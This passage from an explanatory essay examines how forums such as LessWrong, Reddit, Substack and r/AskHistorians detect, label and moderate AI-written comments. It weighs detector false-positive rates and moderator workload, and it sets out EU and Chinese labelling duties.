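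Moderators enforced the part of the policy about style because they could see style, but not how long a writer had spent or what the writer had verified. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* concedes that this made the policy a ban in practice, which moderators applied fairly consistently to new users and "very inconsistently" to existing ones.

The 2026 policy's requirements still depend on how much the chatbot did. Text that a language model wrote or substantially revised must go into a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. Light editing by a model needs no block. A moderator explained that this covers changing a few scattered sentences, but not rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. First-time users are allowed almost no AI text.

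*New LessWrong Editor!* advises people who aren't fluent in English to write in their native language and ask for a word-for-word translation, which usually reads well and doesn't trigger the site's detectors. This is close to the language-only tool imagined earlier, but it does less for people whose difficulty isn't with English. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a user who relied on Claude to turn their thoughts into "normal speak" compared two of their comments in the same thread. The one written with Claude had 13 upvotes, and the one written alone had one. Two comments prove very little, but they help explain why this user felt uneasy about the rule.

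The site could let writers decide whether a text still represents their views. Neel Nanda similarly proposed that authors state that they stand by a piece as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people, including respected members, had been surprisingly bad at judging this. One member's experience in the same discussion supports this. They dictated most of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and said they noticed no loss of quality. They later called the results "basically useless" and said they were rewriting everything by hand, though they mainly blamed their own dictation.

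The marked blocks also have problems. Several readers could hardly see the typeface change that marks a block, and one who follows the site through a feed reader sees no mark at all. Others skip the blocks entirely, which gives writers a reason not to use them.

| Where | AI corrects the grammar | AI writes it, with a label | AI writes it, without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News comments | Forbidden, if read literally | Forbidden | Forbidden |
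| Wikipedia talk pages, by its page on language models | Not addressed | Editors may hide obvious cases | Strongly discouraged; editors may hide obvious cases |
| EA Forum comments | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, though moderators would like to know |
| LessWrong, established users | Allowed | Allowed in a marked block | Forbidden |

LessWrong enforces its policy by automatically rejecting posts that score above a threshold on its AI detector. In 2026 it extended automatic rejection to established users and announced a lower threshold. The merits of a lower threshold depend on how much AI text a site receives. Suppose it raises the share of AI-written posts caught from 70% to 85%, and the share of human posts wrongly rejected from 0.5% to 2%. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, the site catches 45 more of them and wrongly rejects about 10 more human posts. If only 20 are AI-written,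 it catches three more and wrongly rejects about 15 more human posts. The change could be reasonable for a site flooded with AI-written submissions, but it would do more harm than good in an ordinary comment thread.

### Checking accounts and scanning comments

In March 2026, Reddit began asking suspicious accounts to prove that a person was behind them. It selects only accounts whose activity or technical signs, such as how fast they post, make it suspect them. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), users can verify themselves with a passkey (a login stored on a device), a face scan, the identity service World ID, or a government document where the law requires one. Reddit's rules allow AI-written posts, so Rob could pass the check and then paste another AI-written comment.

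The check has one advantage over text detection, which is that a person whom Reddit wrongly suspects of being a bot can show that they are human, while a person wrongly suspected of using a chatbot usually can't show that they wrote a comment. People who take the check give up some privacy, particularly if they have to produce a document.

Novaknown argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview would have passed, since a researcher was behind each one. They might have, but only if one person could vouch for many accounts. Reddit had removed most of the accounts that the researchers disclosed, although Novaknown writes as if nobody had caught them. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure doesn't measure how often it is right. Chen (2026) reported in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* that Reddit also turned to AI for help in July.

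Since 21 July 2026, readers of the newsletter site Substack have been able to run any post, comment or reply of more than 100 words through Pangram's detector, which estimates how much of the text a person wrote. Substack's co-founder Chris Best wants to stop what he calls "Claudefishing", and argues that readers deserve to know whether they are dealing with a person.

Centers (2026), in *Can you trust a machine to decide if a human wrote this?*, accepts that the problem is real and that Pangram may be the best detector available, but objects that the feature encourages readers to become investigators and treats every writer as a potential fraud. The detector gives a score without an explanation, which Centers does not consider proof of authorship.

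A scan might help by preventing some accusations. Readers already suspect one another of using AI, and evidence from Hacker News and Reddit suggests they are bad at identifying AI-written comments. Someone who distrusts a comment because of its dashes may reconsider if the detector attributes it to a person.

How often the scan harms innocent writers depends on its false positive rate, which Pangram's chief executive puts at about one in 10,000. If readers scan 500 of a writer's human-written texts, the chance of at least one false flag is 5% at that rate and 39% at one in 1,000. Both figures assume that errors occur at random and don't fall mainly on writers with a particular style. Readers also choose what to scan, and will probably scan opponents more often than allies.

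The scan needs at least 100 words, so it can't check short retorts, and a poster can avoid it by asking a chatbot for 90 words. Rob's three paragraphs would probably be long enough to scan. A high score would give Ines better grounds for suspicion than her own impression, but she still wouldn't know whether shoppers came back in those other towns.

### What the work costs moderators

Gilbert describes how the moderators of r/AskHistorians handle AI text manually. The forum requires comprehensive answers, and its moderators remove everything else, including jokes, bare links and short replies. They adopted this rule long before chatbots because Reddit's voting system favours early answers, and good answers take time to write. The rule lets them remove a shallow AI-written answer without deciding who wrote it. Shallow answers that people wrote unaided are removed too, but their authors are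 not accused of lying.

Long, fluent answers are harder to deal with. Gilbert writes that the moderators used to spend their time judging a writer's expertise and now also have to judge whether the writer is human. Their policy permits some AI use and lets people appeal. Even so, they have banned real people they mistook for bots. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the forum after a false flag, and an appeal doesn't help those who are too upset to come back.

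The moderators remove all public accusations of AI use. The forum does get bots, but Gilbert finds that accusers seldom identify them. They often accuse real experts, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. People learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities face a disproportionate share of the accusations. Gilbert gives no counts, so this is one moderator's experience, though it matches what several accused writers have said.

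If users report their suspicions privately instead, moderators have to sort the correct reports from the mistaken ones. The earlier reader flags 114 comments out of 1,000 and is right about 16. If each flag became a report that took ten minutes to examine, the unpaid moderators would work for 19 hours, or more than an hour for every AI-written comment they found. Pang and colleagues also cite research on how moderators struggle to maintain quality when they have few tools for detecting AI.

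Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 users of sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit and interviewed 11. They speculate that the most involved users favour tighter regulation and labelling, or no AI at all, while those who mainly read would let good and bad content compete. This pattern would make sense, since active members write the answers that AI text crowds out and also deal with the problems it causes.

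Gilbert credits volunteers with keeping machine-written text less common on Reddit and Wikipedia than on LinkedIn. The volunteers presumably remove a good deal of it, but people also write for different reasons on LinkedIn, so the difference between the sites doesn't show how much moderation achieves. Lloyd's and Gao's studies describe the rules but not their effects.

Nobody seems to have compared how much AI text a debate forum contained before and after it adopted a rule. The Hacker News ban and the EA Forum's policy change each have a clear date, so the comparison should be possible. Researchers would need similar forums whose rules stayed the same as controls. They would also have to account for people who respond to a ban by disguising AI text, because a detector could miss that text and make the ban look more effective than it was.

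### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes two duties concerning AI-written text, both in Article 50, and neither applies to Rob. Lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024 and set these duties to start in August 2026.

Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form, except where the tool only helps with standard editing. The European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply. Rob's chatbot might therefore mark its answer, but Rob has no duty to preserve the mark. Pasting the answer as plain text removes any mark stored in a file, and rewording it can weaken a mark built into the choice of words.

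The other duty applies to people and organisations that use AI to produce text informing the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A dispute over closing a high street could well be a matter of public interest. But the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and Rob was arguing as a resident. If a trade association had an employee post the same three paragraphs, the duty could apply, though the association might avoid it by having someone review the text and taking editorial responsibility.

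China's law goes further. Gao and colleagues describe its labelling measures as the only nationwide rules that require a label on all kinds of AI-generated content in any public online space. Rob's comment would need a label under such a rule, but an official would still have to show that a chatbot wrote it to enforce the rule against him.
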